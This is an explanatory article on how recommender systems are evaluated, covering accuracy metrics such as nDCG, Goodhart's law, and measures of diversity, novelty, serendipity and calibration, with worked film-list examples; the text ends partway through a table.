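# Accuracy as a proxy in recommender systems: what ranking for relevance does to diversity, novelty and user welfare

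## How recommenders are scored, and what the score stands in for

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through, such as the films on a streaming service, the products in a shop or the posts in a social feed. It learns from records of what people chose before. Recommenders came into wide commercial use in the late 1990s, with Amazon an early adopter, and now fill the home pages of most video, music, shopping and social media services.

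Designers mostly compare recommenders by how well they predict a user's next click, purchase or rating. That prediction score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the goal that matters. The goal here is *user welfare*, how much better off a person is over time for having used the service, which usage logs don't measure directly. A list of recommendations can predict someone's behaviour well and still serve that person badly, for instance because its items are all alike or because the person would have found them all anyway. Researchers have argued for over twenty years about how often this happens and whether correcting for it helps.

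### From catalogue to list

Large recommenders usually work in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems*, part of a course for software developers, describes three. Candidate generation cuts the catalogue down to a manageable pool of items, such as those similar to the user's past choices, liked by friends, or popular this week. A scoring model then gives each candidate a *relevance score*, an estimate of how likely the user is to choose or like it, and the system sorts the pool by that score. On a video service, the score might be the probability that the user watches a video, based on viewing history, language, time, and the video's title and tags. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to account for something the score leaves out, such as freshness or variety. Scoring only a small pool saves computing power, so the system can use a model that would be too slow to run on the whole catalogue.

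*X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the social network X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. The design is much the same. According to X, the feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, uses one model to predict the probability that the user will engage with each post, and ranks the posts by a weighted combination of the predictions. *Engagement* means any recorded use, such as clicks, plays, watch time and likes.

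Some newer systems combine the stages in one model. OneRec, which runs on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, generates recommended items directly, much as a language model generates words. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that it handles a quarter of the app's queries. But most generative recommenders still do only the retrieval, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), and OneRec itself works better with a separate scoring step. In a live test, showing the model's own top results matched the older multi-stage system on time spent in the app (+0.01%), while having a separate reward model select from its 512 candidates raised that time by 0.54%.

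### Hiding choices and looking for them

Researchers mostly compare scoring models through *offline evaluation*, which tests them on stored past behaviour without showing their lists to anyone. They take a log of who chose what, hide part of each user's history, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the hidden choices appear in the list it produces.

How researchers hide users' choices for testing matters. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 517 papers, distinguishes random splits from splits by date. In a random split, 80% of the log might go to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to the test. That is simple, but it lets a model use what a user did on Friday to predict what the same user did the Tuesday before. A split by date hides the most recent choices and comes closer to real use.

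An *accuracy metric* turns the result into a number. Early work had recommenders predict star ratings and measured rating error, the average gap between predicted and actual stars; the best-known version, root mean squared error (RMSE), squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that a single two-star miss adds as much to the sum as four one-star misses. Services mostly show lists, however, and people look mainly at the top of them, so researchers borrowed metrics from the study of search engines. Let $L$ be a list of $k$ items and $H$ the set of items that the researchers hid. Then

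$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|L \cap H|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall@}k = \frac{|L \cap H|}{|H|}.$$

Precision is the share of the list that the user really chose. Recall is the share of the user's hidden choices that made it onto the list. Neither depends on the order of the items. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does, because a hit near the top counts for more:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}.$$

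Here $rel_i$ is 1 if the item in position $i$ is one of the hidden choices and 0 otherwise. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible list, which has every hidden choice at the top, so a perfect list has an nDCG of 1.

### Two lists for one viewer

Suppose a viewer's history on a streaming service is 70% romance and 30% action. Candidate generation has returned ten films. Six are romances, R1 to R6, with relevance scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50. Four are action films, A1 to A4, with scores of 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40. The screen has room for five. Sorting by score gives list A, which contains only romances, R1 to R5. A designer who wanted a list closer to the viewer's mix might choose list B, which contains R1, R2, R3, A1 and A2.

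Suppose the researchers hid three films that the viewer really chose: R2, R4 and A2.

| Position | Credit for a hit in nDCG | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | R1 | R1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | R2 (hit) | R2 (hit) |
| 3 | 0.50 | R3 | R3 |
| 4 | 0.43 | R4 (hit) | A1 |
| 5 | 0.39 | R5 | A2 (hit) |

Each list contains two of the three hidden films, so both have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.67. To calculate nDCG, we divide each list's score by the score of the best possible order, which is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. List A scores 1.06 and list B scores 1.02, so their nDCG values are 0.50 and 0.48.

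List A scores about 4% higher, and only because R4 is one place higher in it than A2 is in list B. If the hidden films had been R2, A1 and A2, list B would have had a precision of 0.6 and list A 0.2. One viewer is not enough to compare the lists, so researchers average over thousands. If the relevance scores are sound, though, list A should score higher on average. If the scores are treated as probabilities, the viewer can expect to choose 2.80 films from list A and 2.67 from list B. Sorting by score always maximises expected precision, and the formulas don't include genre. For this viewer, sorting puts all six romances ahead of every action film, since even R6 has a higher score than A1.

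### The case for accuracy

Offline accuracy tests use stored data and need no live service or volunteers, so a researcher can run many algorithms on several datasets quickly and cheaply. Researchers can also use the same data and hide the same user choices from each algorithm, which makes results repeatable and allows a fair comparison between new and old methods.

The alternatives are slow and expensive. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns live users to two versions of its service and compares what they do. In a keynote abstract in Amatriain, Castells and colleagues (2012), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation*, Carlos Gómez-Uribe of Netflix described measurements from live users as often noisy, slow and impossible to repeat. Academics can seldom get such measurements. Netflix ran offline tests before live ones, which is sensible if only because it keeps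 the worst ideas from reaching customers.

Accuracy also matters because an irrelevant list helps nobody. Five films drawn at random from the catalogue would be varied and mostly unfamiliar, but the viewer would close the app. Amazon reported in 2003 that personalised recommendations brought far more clicks and purchases than unpersonalised content did. Even obvious suggestions can be useful. Swearingen and Sinha found in 2001 that people liked to see some items they already knew, which raised their confidence in the system. The serious objection to accuracy is therefore a narrow one, that beyond some point further gains stop helping users or make them worse off.

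Accuracy scores are less comparable across studies than one would hope. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) cites experiments in which standard software packages gave significantly different results for the same algorithm, even with matched settings. Most papers report a single run, and variation from default settings alone is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper reports. A 4% lead like list A's could therefore come from the choice of software.

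### The chain of stand-ins

People value a good offline score because they expect it to lead to engagement once the system goes live. They value engagement as a sign that users are satisfied, and satisfaction as a sign that the service does users good over months and years. Each of these three assumptions can fail in a different way.

One reason offline accuracy can differ from live engagement is that the log holds responses only to items people came across, often because an earlier recommender showed them. In the example, A1 counts as a miss for list B whether the viewer would have hated it or never saw it. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, noted that a user will probably not have rated an item they don't know, so the test is weakest for recommendations of items that are new to the user.

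A recommendation can also be accurate without changing what the user does. Herlocker and colleagues gave the example of a grocery recommender that suggests bananas. The suggestion is highly accurate because almost everyone buys bananas, but every shopper already knows about them. Similarly, famous sights are the easiest travel choices to predict, but *Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025) observes that travellers who want to see them hardly need a recommender. A shop also loses a chance to sell something else when it uses space on the screen to recommend an item the customer would have bought anyway.

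The ways engagement fails as a proxy for satisfaction are more familiar. Google's *Scoring*, from the same developers' course, warns that a system built to maximise clicks may recommend click-bait, which quickly loses users' interest, and that one built to maximise watch time may recommend very long videos when several short ones can be just as good. Designers can adjust the target to reduce such problems. When Twitter (now X) released an earlier ranking formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted with approval that it gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested in this tweet". This helps with posts that people dislike enough to press a button, but does little to stop them wasting an evening on posts they don't mind.

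Satisfaction is a judgement about one list or one evening. A viewer may enjoy every romance on list A but be tired of romances by spring, or never discover a kind of action film they would have loved. The viewer's choices from the list also become training data for the next version of the recommender, a cycle known as a *feedback loop*. Companies do try to look further ahead. Netflix, for example, tracks cancellations to measure *retention*, or whether users come back. But participants in the 2012 workshop observed that effects on loyalty take several months to show, and that businesses rely on short-term indicators such as click rates in the meantime. Retention is a stand-in too, since people stay with a service out of habit or because their friends are there.

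Each imperfect step in the chain further weakens the link between offline accuracy and long-run welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, that the relations are linear, and that the errors at the three steps are unrelated. The correlation between offline accuracy and long-run welfare is then 0.8³, or about 0.51. Accuracy would still help distinguish a bad recommender from a decent one, but it would be a poor guide for choosing between two good ones.

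### Goodhart's law

A loose correlation between a proxy and its goal would be tolerable if it were stable, but optimising the proxy may weaken it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, a later rewording, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

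Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms, each of which has an easy counterpart in recommendation:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest values of an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so the films with the top relevance scores are partly those whose scores happen to be too high.
- *Extremal*: a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes, as when watch time tracks enjoyment among ordinary videos but not among ten-hour ones.
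- *Causal*: acting on the proxy need not move the goal, so putting an item at the top of the screen brings it more clicks without making anyone like it more.
- *Adversarial*: other people exploit the proxy for ends of their own, as when video makers who know that clicks count write misleading titles.

These four kinds of error are not equally harmful. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in its simplest form, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, items with higher scores are still better on average, though less good than their scores suggest, so optimising harder still helps. With the other three, it can make things worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, under which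 it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails, where very large discrepancies are more frequent, favouring the harmful case. For recommenders, the risk is therefore an empirical question about how badly the highest-scoring lists can miss the goal.

### Twenty years of the same complaint

Herlocker and colleagues wrote when rating error was still the main measure of recommenders, and they already suspected that it could not be reduced much further. Many new algorithms had a mean absolute error of about 0.73 stars on five-point film ratings, and all performed about equally well once properly tuned. Part of the reason may be that people rate the same film differently on different days, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Herlocker and colleagues also compared accuracy metrics on 432 variants of one recommendation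 algorithm. The metrics fell into three groups, with strong agreement within each group and little between them, so the choice of metric could change which variant ranked best. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one family of algorithms on one set of film ratings. They concluded that accuracy alone does not give users a satisfying experience, and asked for measures of coverage, novelty and *serendipity*, the quality of an item that is both unexpected and liked.

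McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the recommendations scoring best on standard metrics are sometimes not the ones users find most useful, and that the narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field. They called their arguments informal, and the paper is better read as describing the problem than as showing how large it is.

In 2012 the workshop on evaluation recorded a general consensus that RMSE was an inadequate proxy for user satisfaction, but research practice changed less than opinion. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) described a culture of chasing leaderboards, in which a paper's main or only aim is to beat other algorithms' accuracy by a few percent. The fallacy, named after the US defence secretary during the Vietnam War, is to base decisions on whatever is easiest to count. Jannach and Bauer reviewed 117 recommender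 papers from two large artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. At the field's own conference, the share was almost three in four. They agreed that predicting relevance is essential, but objected that nobody could tell whether the small gains mattered to anyone, and that some came from comparisons with badly tuned older methods.

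Said and colleagues found much the same in 2025. They write that precision, recall and nDCG have replaced RMSE, but that the logic of optimising on a fixed dataset remains. They cite a count showing that even among papers about evaluation itself, 32% use a single metric and over 70% use three or fewer. Offline testing is also common among researchers who think accuracy leaves something out, such as those who study *calibration*, the agreement between the mix of categories in a list and the mix in the user's history. List B is better calibrated than list A. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of this work, found that 88% of the studies tested their methods offline, 8% asked users, and one paper ran a live experiment.

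## How diversity, novelty and serendipity are measured

Accuracy metrics don't measure variety or surprise, so researchers need separate measures for them. Many exist, but the survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that measures of diversity and fairness appeared only sporadically in the papers it covered.

### Variety within a list

*Individual diversity* is how varied the items are that one user sees or consumes. The usual measure is *intra-list distance* (ILD), the average distance between the items in a list, taken two at a time. For a list $L$ of $k$ items,

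$$\text{ILD}(L) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is a number for how different items $i$ and $j$ are. The researcher has to choose $d$. The simplest choice for films is 0 if two films have the same genre and 1 if they don't. List A, with five romances, then scores 0. List B, with three romances and two action films, contains ten pairs, and six of them combine a romance with an action film, so it scores 0.6.

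A list of five films from two genres can score at most 0.6, although the scale runs to 1. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, calls raw ILD difficult to interpret for this sort of reason and proposes dividing it by the highest value that any list of the same length could reach. If the ten candidate films were the whole catalogue, list B would then score 1. Logé has not yet tested the idea on real data.

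Other measures start from the share of the list that each genre takes up. Write $q_g$ for the share of genre $g$. *Category entropy* is

$$H(L) = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g,$$

which is 0 when every item has the same genre and highest when all genres have equal shares. List A scores 0 and list B 0.97 bits, just under the maximum of 1 bit for two genres. Some researchers simply count the genres or report the share of the largest one. Others add up the squares of the shares, which gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration that economists apply to markets. List A has an HHI of 1 and list B 0.52. With distances of 0 and 1, ILD and HHI carry the same information for lists of a given length, since both depend on how likely two films from the list are to share a genre.

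None of these scores depends on the order of the items. List B would score the same with its action films at the top, but as it stands, a viewer who looks at only the first three films sees only romance. The review *Recommender Systems* (2012) describes a version of ILD that gives less weight to items further down the list.

### Variety across users

*Aggregate diversity* is how widely a system spreads exposure over its catalogue, or how much users differ from one another. *Catalogue coverage* is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's list. It ignores how often each item appears, so researchers also use the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. If $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$ are the numbers of times the system shows each of $n$ items, then

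$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j-n-1)\,x_j}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j}.$$

The Gini coefficient of item exposure is 0 when all items get equal exposure and close to 1 when a few items in a large catalogue get nearly all of it. To measure how much recommendations differ between users, one can calculate the share of one user's list that is missing from another's and average it over all pairs of users.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. For example, a system might recommend three films each to Ana, who likes romances, Ben, who likes action films, and Chloe, who likes documentaries. Its catalogue has nine films, three from each of these genres.

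| What the system shows | ILD of each list | Coverage | Gini index | Difference between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user the three films in their favourite genre | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone the same hit from each genre | 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Everyone the same three romances | 0 | 33% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Each user a different film from each genre | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A service that switched from the favourite-genre lists to the three hits would raise every user's individual diversity from the minimum to the maximum, but it would stop showing six of the nine films altogether. So a claim that a recommender "increases diversity" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means diversity within each user's list or across all users.

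Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, build a measure from this distinction. A *filter bubble*, in the activist Eli Pariser's phrase from 2011, is a personalised selection that keeps people from content unlike what they already prefer. *Homogenisation* means that people with different tastes end up consuming similar things. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier studies assumed that less of one meant more of the other. They instead place every genre at a point on a line and calculate, for each user $j$, the mean $\mu_j$ and the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of the genres that the user consumed. Then

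$$\text{filter bubble effect} = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu_j)}{\text{mean of } \sigma_j^2}.$$

The measure divides diversity between users by diversity within them. Ana, Ben and Chloe are in a strong bubble if they each watch only their favourite genres, and are most homogenised if they all watch the same three romances.

The ratio falls when each person's viewing becomes broader, but also when everyone drifts towards the same hits, and few people would consider those changes equally good. Placing genres on a line can also hide differences between viewers. Someone who watches only the middle of the line can have the same mean as someone who watches only the two ends, so the numerator treats them as alike even though they have no film in common.

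### Novelty and serendipity

*Novelty* is how unfamiliar an item is, and the most common formula borrows the idea of self-information from information theory:

$$\text{novelty}(i) = -\log_2 \text{pop}(i),$$

where $\text{pop}(i)$ is the share of users who know item $i$. A film that half of all users know scores 1 bit, one that an eighth of them know scores 3 bits, and one that a thousandth of them know scores about 10. The score of a list is the average over its items. Since no log records who has heard of a film, researchers substitute the share of users who watched or rated it.

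The formula gives an item the same novelty for everyone, so an obscure Korean thriller scores 10 bits even for a viewer who mostly watches Korean thrillers. *Bayesian-Guided Diversity in Sequential Sampling for Recommender Systems* (Bederina and Vie, 2025) instead measures distance from the user's history, by averaging an item's dissimilarity to everything the user chose before. Our viewer's history is 70% romance and 30% action. If the distance between two films is 0 when they share a genre and 1 when they don't, a romance is at an average distance of 0.3 from that history and an action film at 0.7, so list A scores 0.30 and list B 0.46. This measure ignores popularity, so a famous action film and an obscure one both score 0.7.

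Researchers also use "novelty" to mean other things. *Uncovering Recommendation Serendipity with Objective Data-driven Factor Investigation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways an item can be novel: it may be new to the system, new to the user, or forgotten by the user. In search engine research, novelty means the absence of redundancy among the results, which is closer to what recommender researchers call diversity (*Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, 2022). Two papers that report gains in novelty may therefore have measured unrelated things.

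A simple measure of serendipity is the share of the list that is both unexpected and liked:

$$\text{serendipity}(L) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in L} \text{unexpected}(i) \cdot \text{liked}(i),$$

with each term equal to 1 or 0. To decide what is unexpected, researchers often run a very basic recommender and count every item that it doesn't suggest. Suppose the basic recommender suggests only films in a viewer's main genre. A1 and A2 are then unexpected. Only A2 is among the viewer's hidden choices (R2, R4 and A2), so list B has a serendipity of 0.2 and list A has 0.

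But an action film probably wouldn't surprise someone whose viewing is 30% action. If only genres new to the viewer counted as unexpected, both lists would score 0. Jiang and colleagues reviewed more than 130 articles on serendipity and found six general approaches to unexpectedness, two that treat all users alike and four that depend on the user. Some researchers classify items with few ratings as unexpected, while others call the same items novel. Some select items at random to produce unexpectedness.

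The "liked" part of serendipity is hard to measure offline because usage logs seldom record a response to a truly surprising item. Offline serendipity scores are therefore least reliable for the recommendations they are meant to identify.

### Calibration

Harald Steck of Netflix brought calibration to recommenders in 2018, in a paper called *Calibrated Recommendations*. Our viewer's mix of romance and action comes from that paper. Let $p_g$ be the share of genre $g$ in the user's history and $q_g$ its share in the list, with a film that belongs to several genres divided equally among them. Steck measures the gap between the two mixes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

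$$C_{KL} = \sum_g p_g \ln \frac{p_g}{q_g},$$

which is 0 when the mixes agree and grows as they move apart, so lower is better. For list B it is

$$0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats},$$

nats being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For list A the second term has a zero in the denominator, and the divergence is infinite. Steck avoids this by mixing a little of the history into the list's shares. He replaces $q_g$ with $0.99\,q_g + 0.01\,p_g$, after which list A scores 1.13 and list B still scores about 0.02.

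List A's score therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. With 0.1% smoothing instead of 1%, it would be 1.82, while list B's would hardly change. The lists would stay in the same order, but users whose lists lack a genre could dominate an average over many users, and the size of their effect would depend on the constant the researcher chose. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each mix with the average of the two, needs no smoothing. It gives 0.17 bits for list A and 0.008 for list B.

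Steck considers it an advantage that KL divergence is sensitive to small interests. If a genre makes up 2% of a user's history, showing it 1% of the time counts as a bigger error than showing a 50% genre 49% of the time. KL divergence also penalises lopsided lists more than balanced ones. A list with four romances and one action film is ten percentage points away from 70:30, as is list B, but it scores 0.028 and list B scores 0.021. Steck's formula can also weight films by their position. With the position credits from nDCG, list B is 72% romance and 28% action, and its score drops to about 0.001.

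Unlike diversity, calibration has a different ideal for each user. With two genres, the most diverse list is always half romance and half action, while the best-calibrated list matches the user's past interests. For someone who has watched only romances, list A is perfectly calibrated and list B scores 0.50, so their ranking reverses. In their 2025 survey, also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration can reduce diversity in this way for users with a single interest. Steck recognised that matching past interests may keep users in their bubble and suggested adding a small share of every genre to the target.

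Researchers haven't settled on a distance measure either. Most studies in the survey follow Steck in using KL divergence, but four little-known measures did best in a benchmark that compared 57 on film data. Some researchers calibrate to popularity instead of genre, so that a user who mostly watches obscure films gets mostly obscure films. They then have to decide how popular a film must be to count as "popular", and the survey found no agreed way to do so.

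### Credit only for relevant variety

A list of varied items that nobody wants can have high diversity and novelty, so some measures count variety only among relevant items. The best known is α-nDCG. Ordinary nDCG gives a second romance as much credit as the first, apart from the discount for position. As *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* points out, it assumes that each item's relevance can be judged in isolation. In α-nDCG, the credit for a topic shrinks each time the topic comes up again:

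$$\alpha\text{-DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)} \sum_{t} J_{i,t}\,(1-\alpha)^{c_{t,i}}.$$

Here $J_{i,t}$ is 1 if the item in position $i$ is relevant and belongs to topic $t$, and 0 otherwise, and $c_{t,i}$ is the number of relevant items on that topic ranked above position $i$. As with nDCG, we divide the score by that of the best possible order. With α at 0.5, the second relevant romance counts half as much as the first, and a third would count a quarter as much.

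In list A, R2 adds 0.63 and R4 adds half of 0.43 because it is a repeat, for a total of 0.85. In list B, R2 adds 0.63 and A2 adds its full 0.39, for a total of 1.02. The best order puts a romance first, then the action film, then the other romance, and scores 1.88. Dividing by that score gives an α-nDCG of 0.45 for list A and 0.54 for list B, whereas list A was slightly ahead on ordinary nDCG. For this viewer, list B scores higher for any α above about 0.1.

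Novelty metrics can include a similar correction. *Contextual Hybrid Session-based News Recommendation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies each article's self-information by a discount for position and a weight for relevance, which is 1 if the user clicked the article and 0.02 if not. The researchers chose 0.02 arbitrarily, and earlier work had used 0.2. This choice can change which of two articles counts for more. Before the position discount, an unclicked article with 10 bits of self-information contributes 0.2 with the lower weight and 2 with the higher one, while a clicked article with 1 bit contributes 1 in both cases.

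### When the measures disagree

A third list, C, contains a horror film, a western, a musical, a documentary and a children's film. The viewer has never watched any of these genres, and none of the five films is among the hidden choices.

| Measure | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-list distance | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Category entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.97 | 2.32 |
| Distance from history | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1 |
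| Serendipity | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 1.13 | 0.02 | 4.61 |
| α-nDCG | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0 |
| nDCG | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 |

List C is the best of the three on the first three rows and the worst, or tied for worst, on the others. Researchers have long known that the measures can give conflicting results. In 2011, Vargas and Castells complained in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems* that the field lacked a common basis for these measures. The RecSys conference's abstract of that paper adds that nobody had explicitly studied how the metrics related to one another or whether some were equivalent. More recently, Bederina and Vie noted that some diversity metrics rise together while others move in opposite directions.

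Lists like C are easy to produce by accident. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, compared random selections of up to 128 items with selections that a simple search algorithm chose to maximise ILD. When distance was based on genre labels, random films reached 88% of the algorithm's score on average, and random magazines from Amazon 97%. A recommender that picked items at random, without using any information about its users, would therefore score highly on ILD. Most random pairs probably share no label, which puts them at or near the maximum distance.

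Ohsaka and Togashi repeated the test with a different distance measure, which treats two items as close if similar sets of users chose them. Random selections reached only 35% of the algorithm's score for films and 14% for magazines. Random selection can therefore appear nearly ideal or very poor, depending on which features of the items the researcher compares.

ILD also depends on how broad the categories are. If R1 to R5 belong to five different subgenres of romance, and A1 and A2 are both superhero films, then measured by subgenre, list A has an ILD of 1 and list B has an ILD of 0.9. Fine categories can also expose narrowing that broad ones hide. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites research that found convergence within subcategories despite variety across broad categories.

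Topic labels may not capture the diversity that matters in news, since articles on politics, business and sport can share one political outlook. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), which presents software for testing diversity, therefore adds five "normative" measures to the usual ones, including the representation of different viewpoints and the presence of alternative voices. The five measures need labels that most datasets lack.

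### Category counts and filter bubbles

Two recent papers show why it is risky to treat low or falling category counts or entropy as evidence of a filter bubble, as researchers often do.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analyses six months of logs from a news app. Pooled over all users, the recommended articles had an entropy of 0.84, on a scale where 1 is an even spread, and the articles people clicked had 0.54. The gap may partly reflect sample size rather than narrow choices, because small samples tend to look less varied and the logs held about 95,000 recommended items but fewer than 18,000 clicks. Someone who has clicked one article, for example, has an entropy of 0, whatever their tastes.

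To correct for this, Park drew random samples of each user's recommendations, equal in size to the user's clicks. The average entropy gap per user was 0.29 in the raw data, but with matched samples it was 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and 0.01 among those with at least ten. Raw entropy alone would therefore have made the narrowing look much larger than it was. Among users with enough data for a stable comparison, the HHI was still 0.08 higher for clicks than for matched recommendations, meaning that clicks were somewhat more concentrated.

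On days with a logged list of recommendations, only 11% of clicks were on articles in it, and headline sections accounted for most clicks overall. The variety of the lists would therefore have been a poor measure of the variety in what any person read.

In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that low diversity may simply reflect what a user wants. A list of romances has the same entropy whether the user loves romances or wants to escape them and can't. The researchers propose comparing simulated users who actively explore with simulated users who passively rely on the recommender. Their score is the number of categories the system shows the explorers divided by the number it shows the passive users, averaged over several rounds. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a severe bubble, because exploring makes almost no difference.

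Measuring whether users can get out of a bubble is better than counting the categories they see. But the ratio would also be 1 for a system that showed everyone every category, which is not a bubble. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the category count it was meant to replace.

### Optimising a diversity score

Like accuracy, diversity scores are proxies and are subject to Goodhart's law. Steck noted that algorithms tend to do well on the diversity metric they were developed for, but not necessarily on others.

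Ohsaka and Togashi proved that a selection with the highest possible ILD can contain exact duplicates. Suppose we rate films from 0 for light to 1 for dark. Four films at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 have an ILD of 0.56, while two identical light films and two identical dark ones have an ILD of 0.67, so a system that maximises ILD will choose the duplicates. Ohsaka and Togashi also found near-duplicates in real data. When they used an algorithm to select films with dissimilar genres, it had picked films with identical sets of genres by the time it had chosen 23. Duplicates remained frequent when the algorithm also considered relevance. The researchers conclude that ILD is unsuitable for measuring or increasing diversity.

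Their main alternative is *dispersion*, the distance between the two most similar items in a list. It rules out duplicates, and they found it often suitable for choosing items. But it measures a list's diversity poorly, because it is 0 whenever any two items match. Lists A and B both have a dispersion of 0 by genre, since each contains at least two romances.

Other scores are even easier to inflate. A service can reach full catalogue coverage by putting each neglected item at the bottom of one user's list, where that user will probably never see it. A category count goes up if someone attaches more genre labels to each film, even if people watch the same films as before.

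## Why the best-scoring items can make a worse list

A system that sorts by relevance score rates each item on its own, which works well if the user will get something from every item in the list. But someone choosing a film for the evening will watch only one of the five or ten on the screen, and a list of likely choices can still have a poor chance of including the right one.

In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) modeled this problem mathematically. They call a limit on how many of the recommended items a person can use a *consumption constraint*. For example, a viewer may have time for only one film in an evening, and a recruiter may have time to interview only a few job candidates. They argue that accuracy and diversity appear to conflict partly because standard accuracy metrics ignore these limits.

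### Ten slots and one evening

In the model, each item belongs to one type, such as a genre, and the user wants exactly one type at a time. The system is given the probability $p_t$ that the user wants type $t$, but not which type the user wants this time. Items of the right type have a random value, and all other items are worth nothing. In the simplest version, the system has no information about which items of a type will turn out best. It must choose $n$ items to maximize the expected total value of the best $k$ of them.

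Suppose a viewer wants romance on 70% of evenings and action on 30%, and the screen shows ten films. The values of films in the genre the viewer wants that evening follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so half are worth less than 0.7 and about one in twenty is worth more than 3.

If every film shown counts ($k = 10$), each romance adds 0.7 to the expected total and each action film adds 0.3. Ten romances give 7.0, while seven romances and three action films give 5.8. Replacing an action film with a romance always adds 0.4, so the best list is all romance.

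If only the best film counts ($k = 1$), the sum changes. The best of $a$ independent draws from this distribution has an expected value of

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{a}.$$

The expected best of ten draws is 2.93, so the list of ten romances has an expected best value of 0.7 × 2.93 = 2.05. The expected best is 2.59 for seven draws and 1.83 for three, so the mixed list has an expected best value of 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83 = 2.37. This is 15% more than the all-romance list, even though that list has the higher total.

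The reason is diminishing returns. The first romance adds 0.70 to the expected best value, the second 0.35 and the third 0.23, because each new romance helps only if it beats the ones already there. The first action film adds 0.30, more than the third romance. Filling each slot in turn with the film that adds most gives seven romances and three action films, with the last film of each genre adding 0.10.

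The ten romances also fail together on the 30% of evenings when the viewer wants action. Each film's relevance score is an average over both kinds of evening, so it doesn't show that ten high-scoring films might all disappoint on the same night.

A 7:3 list is also perfectly calibrated to the viewer's history. Steck had proposed calibration as a standard that recommendations should meet. In this case, Peng and colleagues arrive at the calibrated list by finding the one that gives the user the best film, without assuming that the user cares about variety.

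### When one genre is the right answer

The best mix depends on how much of the list the viewer will use. With the same ten slots and exponential values, seven romances and three action films remain the best list for someone who watches the best two or three films. For someone who watches four, the best list has nine romances and one action film, and for someone who watches five or more, it has only romances. Sorting by score therefore suits a viewer who watches at least half the list.

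Peng and colleagues warn against concluding that uniform lists are good for people who use everything. Their model leaves out boredom, so a tenth romance in a row is worth as much as the first. A playlist that someone plays from start to finish fits the case of $k = n$, but the listener may well want a change after an hour.

The right amount of diversity also depends on how much better the best items are than the ordinary ones. As the list grows longer and $k$ stays fixed, the best share for each type approaches

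$$\frac{p_t^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ comes from the upper tail of the distribution of values, meaning how common extremely good items are. For the 70/30 viewer it works out as follows.

| How films of the right genre vary in value | $\gamma$ | Romance in a long list |
|---|---|---|
| Either satisfying or not | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform, up to a fixed maximum | 0.5 | 60% |
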